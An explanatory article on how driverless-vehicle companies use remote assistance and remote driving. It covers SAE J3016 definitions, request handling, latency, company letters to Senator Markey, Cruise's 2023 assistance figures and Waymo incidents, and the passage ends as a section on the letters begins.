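# Remote Assistance and Remote Driving in Driverless Vehicle Operations

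## Who is driving when nobody is in the driver's seat

A driverless vehicle is a car, van, truck or shuttle that travels with nobody in the driver's seat. The companies that run these vehicles employ people elsewhere to support them over a wireless network, through either remote assistance or remote driving. In remote assistance, a person answers a question or suggests a way around an obstacle while the vehicle's computers drive. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. A passer-by could not tell which is happening, because the driver's seat is empty in both cases.

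Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels and defines remote assistance and remote driving. SAE wrote this edition with ISO, the international standards body. Its use is voluntary, and it sets no requirements for vehicles. It includes a warning that terms such as "driver" and "operator" may have different meanings in law.

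### The driving task and the levels

SAE International calls the moment-to-moment work of driving the dynamic driving task and divides it into six parts: steering; accelerating and braking; watching the road and recognizing what is on it; responding to what appears; planning maneuvers; and alerting others with lights, horn and signals. Choosing a destination, a departure time or waypoints is not part of the task. Because watching the road is part of driving, a person who keeps watch and stands ready to brake is still driving even when a computer keeps the vehicle in its lane.

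An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. It may work only under certain conditions, such as in a mapped city center or on freeways in fair weather. Engineers call these conditions its operational design domain.

When the system fails, or the vehicle leaves the conditions the system was designed for, the response is called the fallback. Either a person takes over the driving or stops the vehicle, or the ADS stops it. A stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue is called a minimal risk condition. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless car in a city center has a failure, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help. A stop in the vehicle's current lane can also be a minimal risk condition.

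The levels depend on whether a human or the system performs the driving and the fallback. At Level 0, a human performs all the driving and the fallback. At Levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering, speed, or both, but the human is still the driver. A Level 3 ADS drives by itself but relies on a person, the "fallback-ready user," to take over on request. A Level 4 ADS performs both the driving and the fallback within its operational design domain, so nobody has to stand by. A Level 5 ADS does the same without the limits on where and when it can drive. Waymo's robotaxis are the familiar Level 4 example, and *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) places them at that level.

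For remote work, the most important contrast is between Level 4 and Level 0. A Level 0 car has no automation, but it can also travel with an empty driver's seat if someone steers it over a network. The main example is Vay, whose "teledrivers" control cars this way. An empty seat is therefore not evidence of automation, and SAE notes in its definition that "Remote driving is not driving automation."

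### Why an automated fleet still needs people

A Level 4 vehicle can, by definition, bring itself to a safe stop without help, but the definition does not require it to be able to resume driving on its own. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) explain in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation* that many systems can detect their own uncertainty about how to proceed, and a person can then resolve what the software cannot. Rare situations matter more as fleets grow because larger fleets encounter more of them.

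Driverless vehicles still need remote support. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2025), a standard for Level 4 shuttles and delivery vehicles that travel at up to 32 km/h on fixed routes, gives a commercial reason: a service may have to continue outside its operational design domain. The standard describes ordinary situations in which a vehicle has to pull out of a bus bay, enter an intersection, get past an obstacle, or cope with weather outside its design conditions.

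Running a driverless fleet also involves plenty of human work that has little to do with driving. SAE International lists checking that vehicles are ready, dispatching them, authorizing trips, handling emergencies and breakdowns, answering customers, dealing with the police and making repairs. One employee may do several of these jobs, but SAE separates dispatching from remote assistance, so sending a car to a new destination does not count as helping it drive.

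### The two definitions, and a word to avoid

SAE International defines remote assistance as "event-driven provision, by a remotely located human," of information or advice to a driverless vehicle, so that the trip can continue when the automated driving system (ADS) cannot manage a situation. The ADS performs the entire driving task throughout, as well as any fallback. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle stops at unannounced roadworks and a remote assistant gives it a new path around them. In the other, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the vehicle to proceed.

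Remote driving is "real-time performance of part or all" of the driving task or the fallback, by a remote driver. The category is broad because it includes performing only part of either. The remote driver also performs or completes the monitoring, and has the authority to overrule the ADS on steering and speed. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, repeats the definition and the provision on overruling the ADS.

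Distance from the vehicle has little to do with whether someone is a remote driver under J3016. A person who stands beside a car and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself counts as one, because that person is watching for obstacles and lets go of the button if a dog runs in. A police officer who tells a driverless car over a loudspeaker to ignore a stop sign does not count, because the officer has changed the conditions in which the ADS drives but the ADS is still driving.

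The line between remote assistance and remote driving is less clear than these examples suggest. Planning maneuvers and recognizing objects are both part of the driving task, which the ADS is supposed to perform completely, yet a remote assistant may supply a path or identify a bag. Bogdoll and colleagues argue that, on a strict reading, a remote assistant may identify an object but may not pass that classification to the ADS. They could not settle where systems that accept such classifications belong, but assigned them to Levels 4 and 5. A competing British definition matters most for these cases between advice and control.

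SAE avoids the word "teleoperation" because people use it inconsistently, and the survey by Bogdoll and colleagues shows this inconsistency among companies. Fernride, a German company, used it for direct control of a vehicle. Zoox, a robotaxi developer, had "teleoperators" who suggested paths and labeled objects. Ottopia, which sells remote operation technology, used the word for both kinds of work. A company's use of the word therefore doesn't show whether a remote person is driving. The inconsistency is older than driverless cars. In 1989 the engineer Thomas Sheridan wrote that teleoperation most commonly meant direct and continuous human control but could also include supervision of a machine that acts partly on its own.

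The 2021 definitions were still in force in September 2026, although ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which is technically equivalent to J3016, was under review. Work on a successor began in August 2023 and was still at the committee-draft stage in May 2026. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, call J3016 today's prevalent taxonomy but report a general consensus that it deals poorly with collaboration between humans and machines. This weakness matters for remote support because "Level 4" means that the vehicle can stop safely by itself, but does not specify how often it needs a person in order to move on.

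### An empty car behind a delivery truck

Suppose an empty car comes up behind a delivery truck blocking its lane, and the only way past is to cross a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, used a nearly identical case to explain remote assistance and remote driving in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an interview with the organization's magazine editors.

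The first case is remote assistance, with a Level 4 ADS in the car. The ADS detects the truck, stops, and sends a request to the operations center. A remote assistant looks at the camera images, sees somebody unloading boxes, concludes that the truck will not move soon, and sends an instruction to go around it, perhaps with a suggested path. The ADS then tracks the oncoming traffic, finds a gap, and controls the steering and speed. It also brakes if a cyclist comes out from behind the truck. Both the assistant and the ADS perceive the scene, but only the ADS has to follow it from instant to instant. They also share the decision, with the assistant judging that passing is reasonable and the ADS determining when and how to do it safely.

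If the connection drops before the instruction arrives, the car stays where it is and blocks the traffic behind it. If the connection drops when the car is halfway past the truck, the ADS keeps driving, as it has been all along. This is why Bogdoll and colleagues write that remote assistance places no real-time requirements on the human. The definition covers only the division of labor, not how well a particular ADS handles the oncoming lane.

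With remote driving, the person looks at the same street through the car's cameras, decides that the truck is not about to move, checks for oncoming traffic on a screen, and steers around the truck with a joystick or wheel linked wirelessly to the car's steering and brakes. The person handles perception, decisions and motion. If the car has an ADS, the remote driver has taken over from it. If the car has none, the person has been driving since the trip began, so the car never sent a request for help.

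The pictures always reach the remote person a little late. ISO defines the resulting "distance error due to latency" as the largest difference between how far away another road user is and how far away it appears to the remote person. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, for example, a car approaching at 50 km/h is nearly three meters closer than it looks on the screen.

If this connection drops halfway past the truck, nobody is steering. Unless an ADS on board can resume driving, some automatic function has to stop the car. For a Level 3 vehicle, SAE International describes such a function, the "failure mitigation strategy," which brings the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path when the person who should take over fails to do so. Such a stop is more dangerous beside the truck than behind it, because it leaves the empty car in the oncoming lane.

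Wendling concluded from her example that the vehicle that needs remote driving is Level 3 and the one that needs only remote assistance is Level 4. Other sources do not follow this division so strictly. Bogdoll and colleagues place remote driving at Levels 1 and 2, and describe a Level 4 vehicle as dropping into that range while a person drives it. The 2025 ISO standard permits remote driving of Level 4 vehicles under very limited conditions, and gives the vehicle two separate alerts, a "request for information" and a "request for driving." J3016 itself describes a Level 4 campus delivery vehicle that breaks down and parks itself at the roadside, after which a remote driver drives it back to its yard.

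These accounts are mostly consistent if a vehicle's automation level depends on what its designers rely on to perform the fallback. The campus vehicle reached a safe stop before anyone took over, so it remains Level 4. A vehicle whose designers rely on a remote driver for the fallback is Level 3, regardless of what its maker calls it.

It is doubtful how far anyone should rely on a remote person as the fallback for a Level 3 vehicle. The 2021 edition of J3016 newly allowed for a driverless Level 3 vehicle, provided the remote person can respond both to requests from the ADS and to evident failures in the vehicle. The second condition is demanding. In SAE's example, a burst tire, a person in the driver's seat would feel the vehicle pull to one side, but a remote person would need some other way to notice. According to a summary by Bogdoll and colleagues, Cummings and colleagues considered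 network delays and human reaction times too serious a problem for Level 3 use. They mostly had in mind slow remote driving, at up to 15 km/h.

### Three questions that separate the models

The answers to three questions will show whether a company uses remote assistance or remote driving, or at least where its arrangement mixes the two. Job titles and marketing terms are not reliable evidence of this.

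In remote assistance, the automated driving system (ADS) controls the vehicle's motion, even when it follows a path that a person suggested. In remote driving, a person controls some or all of the motion in real time.

A remote driver can overrule the ADS on steering and speed. SAE gives a remote assistant no such authority, and the word "advice" implies that the vehicle may reject the assistant's input. Whether a vehicle can do so depends on how its engineers built it.

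Remote assistants and remote drivers have different responsibilities when something fails. A Level 4 ADS must reach a minimal risk condition without relying on anyone. A remote driver must act for as long as the connection lasts, and after that the car depends on whatever automatic stop its builders gave it. ISO's *Road Vehicles*, a committee draft on human remote support for low-speed automated driving, covers the remote assistant but excludes the remote driver, whose role would bring "additional human requirements." Legislators have not always used SAE's terms to define who is legally the driver.

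## How a remote assistance request works

A remote assistance request begins when the vehicle's ADS detects an ambiguous situation and sends a question to an operations center. The ADS keeps driving or waits until a person answers, then checks the answer against current conditions before acting. Most of the public detail about this process comes from letters that seven companies wrote to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, after he asked about their remote staff. The letters describe how the companies designed their systems but contain few figures on how well those systems perform.

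Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that specialists at Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, supply human context when a truck sends a "trigger," much as a dispatcher does for a human driver.

### Sending the question

A trigger is an event or condition that prompts a vehicle to seek help. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group linked to SAE, uses the term in *Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) for conditions beyond what the ADS is designed to handle. Developers choose the triggers in advance, and if they choose badly, the vehicle may never ask for help. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, made this point to AutoVision News in *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. Frequent calls for help did not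 worry him as a safety matter, but a vehicle "driving confused without realizing it" did.

Companies differ on whether the vehicle stops before requesting assistance. Motional, a robotaxi developer, told the senator in its letter that its car typically comes to a safe stop first, and that most interactions take place while the car is stationary or moving very slowly. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote that Waymo's ADS may send a question even when it can confidently proceed, and that it keeps driving and making decisions while it waits for an answer. He added that the ADS resolves the question before an agent has answered in the "vast majority" of cases.

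If so, a count of Waymo's requests would greatly overstate how often people influence its cars. Outsiders cannot check the proportion, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Motional did disclose that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. This is evidence that its cars now get past most such obstacles without help, but it doesn't show how the total number of interactions changed.

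The ADS must also recognize when to wait for the answer. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a robotaxi operated by Cruise that struck a pedestrian in San Francisco. The car sent a crash alert to its operations center, but its software had misdiagnosed the collision, and it began to pull over without waiting for a reply, dragging the pedestrian underneath it.

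The vehicle sends a view of its surroundings along with its question. Waymo's explainer *Fleet response* (2024), which uses the company's earlier name for remote assistance, shows an agent with live feeds from the exterior cameras and a 3D graphic of what the software has perceived. The agent can also rewind the feeds to see how the situation arose. Comparing the feeds with the graphic can reveal what the software has got wrong. Zoox also shows its staff what the ADS plans to do next.

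### Finding a person and getting an answer

*A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit research organization MITRE that drew on visits to operations centers, distinguishes assignment-based from queue-based allocation of requests to agents. Waymo uses a common pool of agents. According to McNamara, its system matches each request with a free agent trained and certified for that type of request, and the agent returns to the pool afterward. Some requests are as simple as checking whether a car is clean or occupied, while others call for a path around an obstacle.

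An agent's next request may come from a different car in a different city, so the agent starts each one without having followed the trip. Assigning requests this way keeps staffing flexible, but the agent has to understand an unfamiliar street within seconds.

The network accounts for only a small part of the delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, in the Philippines. Senator Markey's office collected figures from other companies, including Motional, whose latency was 300 milliseconds from vehicle to assistant and 80 milliseconds in the other direction. At Waymo, the total time from question to answer, including the agent's time to look and respond, averages "a matter of seconds."

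If an agent takes five seconds to answer, a cyclist riding at 20 km/h travels about 28 meters in that time. The answer can be out of date even over a perfect connection, and moving the agent closer to the car would help little. The senator's office considers the reported latency a serious risk, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established the latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous.

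### Checking the answer against the street

The answer may be out of date when it arrives, so the ADS has to check it before acting on it. May Mobility, which operates driverless vehicles for public transit and ride services, says in its letter that its ADS can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion if road conditions warrant it. The system also blocks expired commands, which should prevent a very late answer from setting the vehicle in motion. Motional's ADS does its own evaluation when it is about to carry out a suggestion and does not proceed if it detects an object in the planned path.

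Waymo has published a video of such a delay. An agent suggests a route, but the ADS has detected a cyclist who will soon be in the way, so the car waits. According to McNamara, once the road clears, the car backs up to make room, the agent proposes that it merge back onto the road, and the car does so. The scene appears to be one that Waymo captions as a blocked, narrow street, where the agent lets a truck through by guiding the car onto a private driveway that it would not normally use.

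The video illustrates the division of labor well. The agent permitted an unusual maneuver and provided a way to carry it out, and the ADS chose when to do it. The video is weak evidence of reliability because Waymo selected the example and one success doesn't show how often the process fails.

A vehicle can most easily check advice against what its sensors detect, such as a cyclist in a suggested path. Sensors are less help when the vehicle has asked what a sign or signal means, because it requested help after failing to interpret the sign or signal itself. Senator Markey's office, citing a federal investigation, reports that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an agent.

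### When the answer is late or the connection fails

A stopped car can wait where it is for a response, but a truck on a freeway is less able to wait. Interiano writes that if a specialist does not respond, Aurora's truck performs a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Under Aurora's safety requirements, a missing response should not affect the truck's safety.

Companies plan for a broken connection in much the same way. In the letters to the senator, Motional describes a maneuver in which the car moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and comes to a controlled stop. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over. If one of Waymo's centers goes down, the system reassigns its work to another. Zoox tries to prevent long waits by tracking how busy its staff are, and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary.

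Senator Markey's office finds these arrangements less reassuring. It argues that a vehicle that has to stop when it cannot reach its assistant relies on timely human information to get through uncertain situations. It adds that the plan assumes the vehicle can reach a safe stop without guidance. The office is right that the vehicle needs this help to keep the service running, but that does not show it needs a person to stay safe. The assumption about reaching a safe stop matters most, and testing is needed to establish whether a particular Level 4 vehicle can do so by itself on a particular road.

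Some problems can't be solved remotely. In those cases, Motional leaves the car in its minimal risk condition and may send field staff. Waymo has a roadside team that can retrieve a car manually.

### From confirming a fact to drawing a path

Assistants' inputs differ in how much of the vehicle's motion they determine. Confirming a fact determines the least. In an example from Waymo, a car reaches a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones and sends a request to confirm which lane they are meant to close. The assistant identifies the lane but gives no instruction to move. The ADS adds this fact to its model of the road and plans accordingly.

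Approval goes further, because the assistant accepts a specific plan that the vehicle has worked out. In remote guidance at Argo AI, a former developer of self-driving cars, operators only authorized tasks that the ADS had recommended, according to Bogdoll and colleagues. AVSC's director, Darcyne Foldenauer, described a typical case to AutoVision News, in which construction equipment blocks a lane and temporary lines on the road lead onto the shoulder, where the vehicle may not normally drive. The ADS plans to follow the lines but needs confirmation that it may. The assistant looks at the sensor data and approves.

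An assistant can also narrow the vehicle's choices without specifying a route. Waymo's agents can mark a lane as closed or ask the vehicle to use a particular lane. Motional's can suggest two lane changes in succession to get around a congested pickup area.

For the most detailed guidance, the assistant places waypoints or draws a path. Waymo uses proposed paths only in its most complex scenarios and describes them as something for the vehicle "to consider."

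Bogdoll and colleagues rank remote inputs by how capable the vehicle has to be, on a scale from 0 to 5 that is separate from SAE's levels of automation. At level 0, a person only observes. Levels 1 and 2 are remote driving, with automatic collision avoidance added at level 2. At level 3, the person helps the vehicle perceive, for instance by classifying an object or reading a hand gesture. At level 4, the person provides goals or waypoints, and at level 5, the person authorizes an option the vehicle has generated. Classifying an object ranks below providing waypoints, even though it constrains the vehicle's motion less, because a vehicle that needs the classification has not yet interpreted the scene.

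### What the onboard planner still computes

A person can draw a route without driving the car because a path is different from a trajectory. A path is a line on the ground, written as a position *p*(*s*), where *s* is the distance traveled along the line. A trajectory adds time with a function *s*(*t*), the distance the car has covered at each moment *t*. The path determines where the car will go, but its speed depends on *s*(*t*), and the car stands still while *s* is constant.

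In waypoint guidance, the person marks a series of points. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes how software fits these points into a path and sends it to the vehicle, where the onboard trajectory planner tries to track the path while accounting for what the perception system detects. The vehicle's actual route can therefore deviate somewhat from the points. The planner still computes *s*(*t*), and it can also make small changes to *p*(*s*). Waymo has not published its planner's design, but in the cyclist video the car had a path and waited to start along it, which fits this pattern.

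This method tolerates network delay well because nobody is steering over the connection, but it requires more of the vehicle's own software to be working. If the perception system has failed, even well-chosen waypoints may be of little use.

The method of Schitz and colleagues (2020), described in the same survey, gives the vehicle more freedom. The person clicks waypoints with a mouse, and software builds a corridor along them. The vehicle then computes its own collision-free path inside that corridor. For example, the person may decide to pass an obstacle on the left, and the vehicle works out the exact path and speed.

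In collaborative planning, the person interacts directly with the vehicle's planner, which uses their input to generate a new trajectory. *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025) uses this method, citing earlier findings that it takes less mental effort than waypoint or trajectory guidance, reduces the risk from human error, and works better on an unstable network. The method also reuses the vehicle's existing planner.

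Trajectory guidance is on the boundary between advice and remote driving. The person defines every parameter of the trajectory, including its timing (both *p*(*s*) and *s*(*t*) in the notation above), and the vehicle follows it. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) classes this as remote driving even though the vehicle does its own steering, whereas the 2025 study of collaborative planning counts it as a way to assist an ADS. Trajectory guidance can also be a lot of work for the person. *Trajectory Guidance* (2024) notes that some versions require them to keep supplying new segments, and suggests defining longer trajectories with a mouse and keyboard.

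### What the 2023 best practice permits and excludes

AVSC published its best practice in November 2023 to clear up confusion between remote assistance and remote driving. The guidance is voluntary and adopts SAE's definition. The French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate summarized it in an appendix to a paper on remote intervention (DGITM, 2024).

According to that summary, a remote assistant may confirm or change a planned maneuver or trajectory, classify an unknown object, temporarily modify a driving policy, or temporarily change a zone, for example by closing an area after an emergency. The best practice thus accepts object classification, which Bogdoll and colleagues had, two years earlier, found hard to reconcile with SAE's definition.

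Like SAE's definition, the best practice excludes real-time driving, fallback and dispatch. It also treats customer support and contact with the police as separate functions.

DGITM reproduces a distinction between tactical driving functions, which take seconds, and operational ones, which take milliseconds. Choosing a lane or deciding to overtake is tactical, so an assistant can contribute. Steering to stay in the lane and braking for a sudden hazard are operational, and the ADS must do them alone. A proposal for United Nations guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs as *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, likewise describes remote intervention as support for tactical functions while the ADS performs the whole driving task.

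The most disputed part of the best practice is its position on safety. AutoVision News reports that it treats remote assistance as "non-safety critical" because assistants have no duty to notice a danger and intervene. Rudin and colleagues argue that companies should develop and operate remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it introduces no safety risks. AVSC's position concerns who has the duty to prevent a crash, which it assigns to the ADS, but an assistant without that duty can still contribute to a crash by giving a wrong answer. Rudin and colleagues' position is therefore the more sensible basis for deciding how carefully to design and test the process.

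In August 2026, AVSC added a companion document, *Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (AVSC, 2026), on how to train, qualify and assess remote assistants.

### Help on request and continuous monitoring

Answering requests is a separate job from monitoring vehicles. AVSC defines monitoring as continual oversight of a vehicle from beyond the line of sight, and lists it separately from assistance. Waymo says its agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles, and rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish. Zoox does monitor its fleet, but says its tacticians are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends a request.

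Whether remote monitoring counts as driving depends on its purpose. An employee who checks a map for stalled robotaxis is managing a fleet, while someone who follows the road through a car's cameras, ready to brake, is already driving in SAE's sense. Koopman notes that some companies employ remote staff as continuously attentive safety drivers. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman argues that the choice between "assistant" and "driver" is too simple, and separates supervisors from people who make decisions and people who respond to problems.

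Some official definitions of remote assistance do not require a request from the vehicle. DGITM allows an intervention to start with the vehicle, a passenger, or a remote operator who thinks the vehicle needs help. The British standards body BSI removed "event-driven" from its definition of remote assistance, though the definition still excludes driving, fallback and immediate safety-critical interventions (BSI, 2023).

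When remote staff help only on request, they may not notice a car that has misread the road and hasn't requested help. Continuous monitoring could catch that car, but it requires far more staff time, and Koopman warns that people react more slowly after a long period without having to intervene.

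## What Waymo, Cruise and Zoox say their remote staff can do

Waymo, Zoox and Cruise all say that their remote staff give advice while the car drives itself. Their more detailed accounts differ on whether anyone watches the cars between requests and on how much help the cars need. Most of this information comes only from the companies, although federal investigators, an auditor and San Francisco officials have each seen part of Waymo's operation.

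The 2026 accounts were replies to a letter Senator Markey sent the seven companies on February 3. An accompanying release quoted his warning that hostile actors might physically take over an overseas center and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The companies therefore had good reason to stress what their staff cannot do. Interiano writes that Aurora's trucks accept no remote steering, braking or accelerator commands from anyone, whether an employee or an intruder. Tesla's remote staff, however, can sometimes drive a car directly. If the other companies' systems work as they describe, an intruder at one of their assistants' desks could send false answers but could not steer. This is somewhat reassuring, but it leaves open how much harm a false answer could do.

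### Who is watching the cars

Waymo's denial that its agents monitor vehicles is narrow. In his letter, McNamara writes that agents do not passively watch cars "with the expectation to identify when intervention is needed." This rules out an employee whose job is to spot trouble before the car does, but not other kinds of monitoring, and Waymo says that it monitors the connection to its cars. Outsiders easily miss this distinction, as when Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) described about 70 agents "overseeing some 3,000 robotaxis," which is the role that Waymo says they do not have.

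Zoox monitors its fleet, but Christopher Nalevanko, the company's general counsel, writes that tacticians are not "in the loop" until a robotaxi asks for help. Both can be true if monitoring means following the state of the fleet and being "in the loop" means contributing to a car's decisions. Nalevanko does not explain what the monitoring involves. Tacticians could be watching a map of vehicle locations or camera feeds, and they would learn very different things from each.

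The difference from Waymo may matter most when a car first asks for help. A Zoox tactician who has been following the fleet may already know something about the car's situation, while a Waymo agent comes from a shared pool and starts without that background. Neither company says that a person would notice if a car misread the road and didn't ask for help.

The smaller operators use less precise language. James Owens, the chief legal officer of Nuro, which develops driving systems for other companies' vehicles, refers to "remote assistants who supervise vehicles," although the rest of his letter describes help for a vehicle that meets something uncertain or unusual. Nicole DuPuis of May Mobility mentions the rate at which the company's remote team "initiates sessions." Taken literally, this means that staff start some sessions without waiting for the vehicle, but it may be a careless way of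 saying that they answer requests.

Motional is more explicit that a person can take the lead. Samuel Wempe, its head of government relations, writes that in limited circumstances, such as at an emergency scene, an agent may direct the vehicle to move or to stop safely. This is closer to commanding the vehicle than to answering a request from it, although Motional says that its ADS still decides how to carry out the maneuver safely. Motional also says it does not use "remote assistance operators", but the Remote Vehicle Assistance agents it describes do much the same work.

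### What staff may tell a vehicle

Waymo's agents do very different kinds of work, and its software gives them only the tools they are certified to use. The Event Response Team, a senior group based entirely in the United States, handles collisions and other emergencies. Its members talk to police and riders, coordinate towing, and collect the data that Waymo must report to regulators. Waymo counts them among its remote assistance agents, although much of this work falls outside SAE International's definition of remote assistance.

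The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government, describes one example of this work in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). According to the report, an unoccupied Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, causing minor injuries. The car braked and stopped in its lane. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, where it stayed until the police came.

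This largely fits Waymo's description, in that someone in the United States handled the collision and directed the car without driving it. But McNamara writes that the ADS is designed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from a person, whereas this car stayed in the travel lane until the agent gave it directions. The NTSB does not explain why. Staying put may well have been safer, given what happened when Cruise's car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

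Zoox's tacticians have a shorter list of tasks. Nalevanko says they might assess a scene or suggest a path. He also writes that Zoox has validated its ADS to perform "all key functions" of the driving task. Wempe, by contrast, says Motional's ADS performs the entire task, as SAE requires at Level 4. The word "key" may only reflect a lawyer's caution, but Zoox does not say which functions it considers key.

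At May Mobility, agents suggest driving choices or approve ones the vehicle proposes when a choice may take the vehicle beyond behavior the company has approved in advance. Nuro says only that its assistants give "limited, structured input," and gives little detail about what they can ask a vehicle to do.

The companies also differ in how much authority they say the ADS has over that input. May Mobility says its system must validate and approve any suggestion. Waymo says its ADS "can also reject" suggestions, and elsewhere that it is designed to refuse unsafe paths. Requiring the ADS to approve every suggestion is a stronger commitment than allowing it to reject some, although the software may behave the same way at both companies. Of the seven companies, only Tesla says its staff may take direct control of a car, at low speed, while Waymo discloses a 2 mph recovery tool that it has never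 used outside training.

Aurora likens its specialists to dispatchers, while Waymo rejects the senator's comparison with aircraft dispatchers, but the two companies are referring to different jobs. A trucking dispatcher can report a road closure and let the driver handle it, which fits Aurora's point that the truck remains in charge. McNamara, a former naval aviator, objects to the aircraft comparison because dispatching a flight carries continuous responsibility.

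Aurora's comparison fits the relationship between adviser and driver, but it is still awkward because the industry's own guidance, AVSC's 2023 best practice, says that dispatch is not remote assistance. Aurora says it led the work behind that document.

### Cruise's figures from 2023

Cruise, then owned by General Motors, is the only one of these companies to have published how often its cars requested remote assistance. It did so during the crisis that followed a collision in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, in which one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian. California regulators withdrew its permits to run cars without a driver aboard, and Cruise grounded its driverless fleet nationwide.

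A month later, the New York Times reported that Cruise's workers had intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* quotes the newspaper's statement that staff frequently had to "do something to remotely control a car" after it signaled a problem. The report gave little detail about what the workers did.

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder and chief executive, replied in a comment on the discussion site Hacker News. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* reproduces the comment with CNBC's follow-up reporting. Vogt wrote that Cruise's cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time on average in complex urban environments. He said the newspaper's figure counted how often cars opened a session, and that many cars resolved the problem before a person looked at it. Many other sessions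 were quick requests to confirm that the car could proceed, while some took longer because staff had to guide the car through a tricky situation.

A Cruise spokesperson then told CNBC that a remote assistance session began every four to five miles, not every 2.5, and that staff answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds. Cruise spokesperson Tiffany Testo said typical reasons for a session were blocked paths and unidentified objects. She described the help as "wayfinding intel" and denied that anyone controlled the cars remotely.

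Cruise's two main figures suggest that the average session lasted about half a minute to a minute, if its cars averaged 12 mph. Cruise did not give an average speed, but 12 mph is plausible for city streets. At that speed, a car that began a session every 4.5 miles would begin one every 22.5 minutes, and 2 to 4% of that time is 27 to 54 seconds. Many sessions may have ended within seconds, as Vogt said, but others must have lasted much longer to produce that average. The three-second figure is consistent with this because it measures how soon someone answered, not how long the help continued.

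Cruise and the New York Times roughly agreed on how often remote staff were involved, but disagreed about whether the staff were controlling the cars. As Cruise described it, the work was remote assistance as SAE defines the term, but Cruise published no session records that would settle the disagreement.

Vogt also wrote that the amount of assistance was already so low that reducing it much further would save little money, and that having people review some situations was useful. In 2026, by contrast, Waymo's McNamara said that improvements to the ADS had materially reduced requests per mile and that he expected the decline to continue. Waymo has not published figures over time that show the size of the decline.

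Cruise did not operate long enough to show whether Vogt was right. He resigned in November 2023 (Fortune, 2023). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and resources needed to expand it (Fortune, 2024). Neither reason was specific to remote assistance. Cruise's figures cover only its own cars in 2023, so they don't show how often Waymo or Zoox robotaxis request help today.

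### Evidence from outside Waymo

In 2025, TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance program and spent several days at one of its centers. According to McNamara, the auditors considered whether the agents' activities met the definition of remote assistance, as Waymo claims, rather than remote driving, and confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed AVSC's best practice. He says that, to Waymo's knowledge, no other company has undergone an audit of this kind.

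The audit bears directly on what the agents do and is better evidence than a company's description of itself. It covered the design of the program, including training and daily operations. McNamara reports no findings from it about how often the cars need an agent or how often agents give wrong answers.

On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars began to stall in the streets. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that a spike in remote assistance requests had created a backlog, which led to delays and congestion. The cars' software prompted them to request a confirmation check.

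As a result, at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo apologized and said the surge had also slowed answers on its hotline for first responders.

Two months later, McNamara told the senator that answers arrive in "a matter of seconds" on average and that cars resolve most of their questions alone. Both statements can be true of an ordinary day, but during the blackout many cars were stuck at dark intersections waiting for a person to respond. As far as these accounts show, nobody drove the stalled cars away remotely, which supports Waymo's claim that its agents do not drive. The blackout also shows that the service can depend on those agents much more heavily than an average suggests.

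### What the letters left out

The senator asked each company how often its vehicles began remote assistance sessions, and in what proportion of those sessions a person's input changed the vehicle's driving plan. He also asked about any crash, disengagement or near-miss to which remote assistance had contributed. The companies other than Tesla replied as follows.

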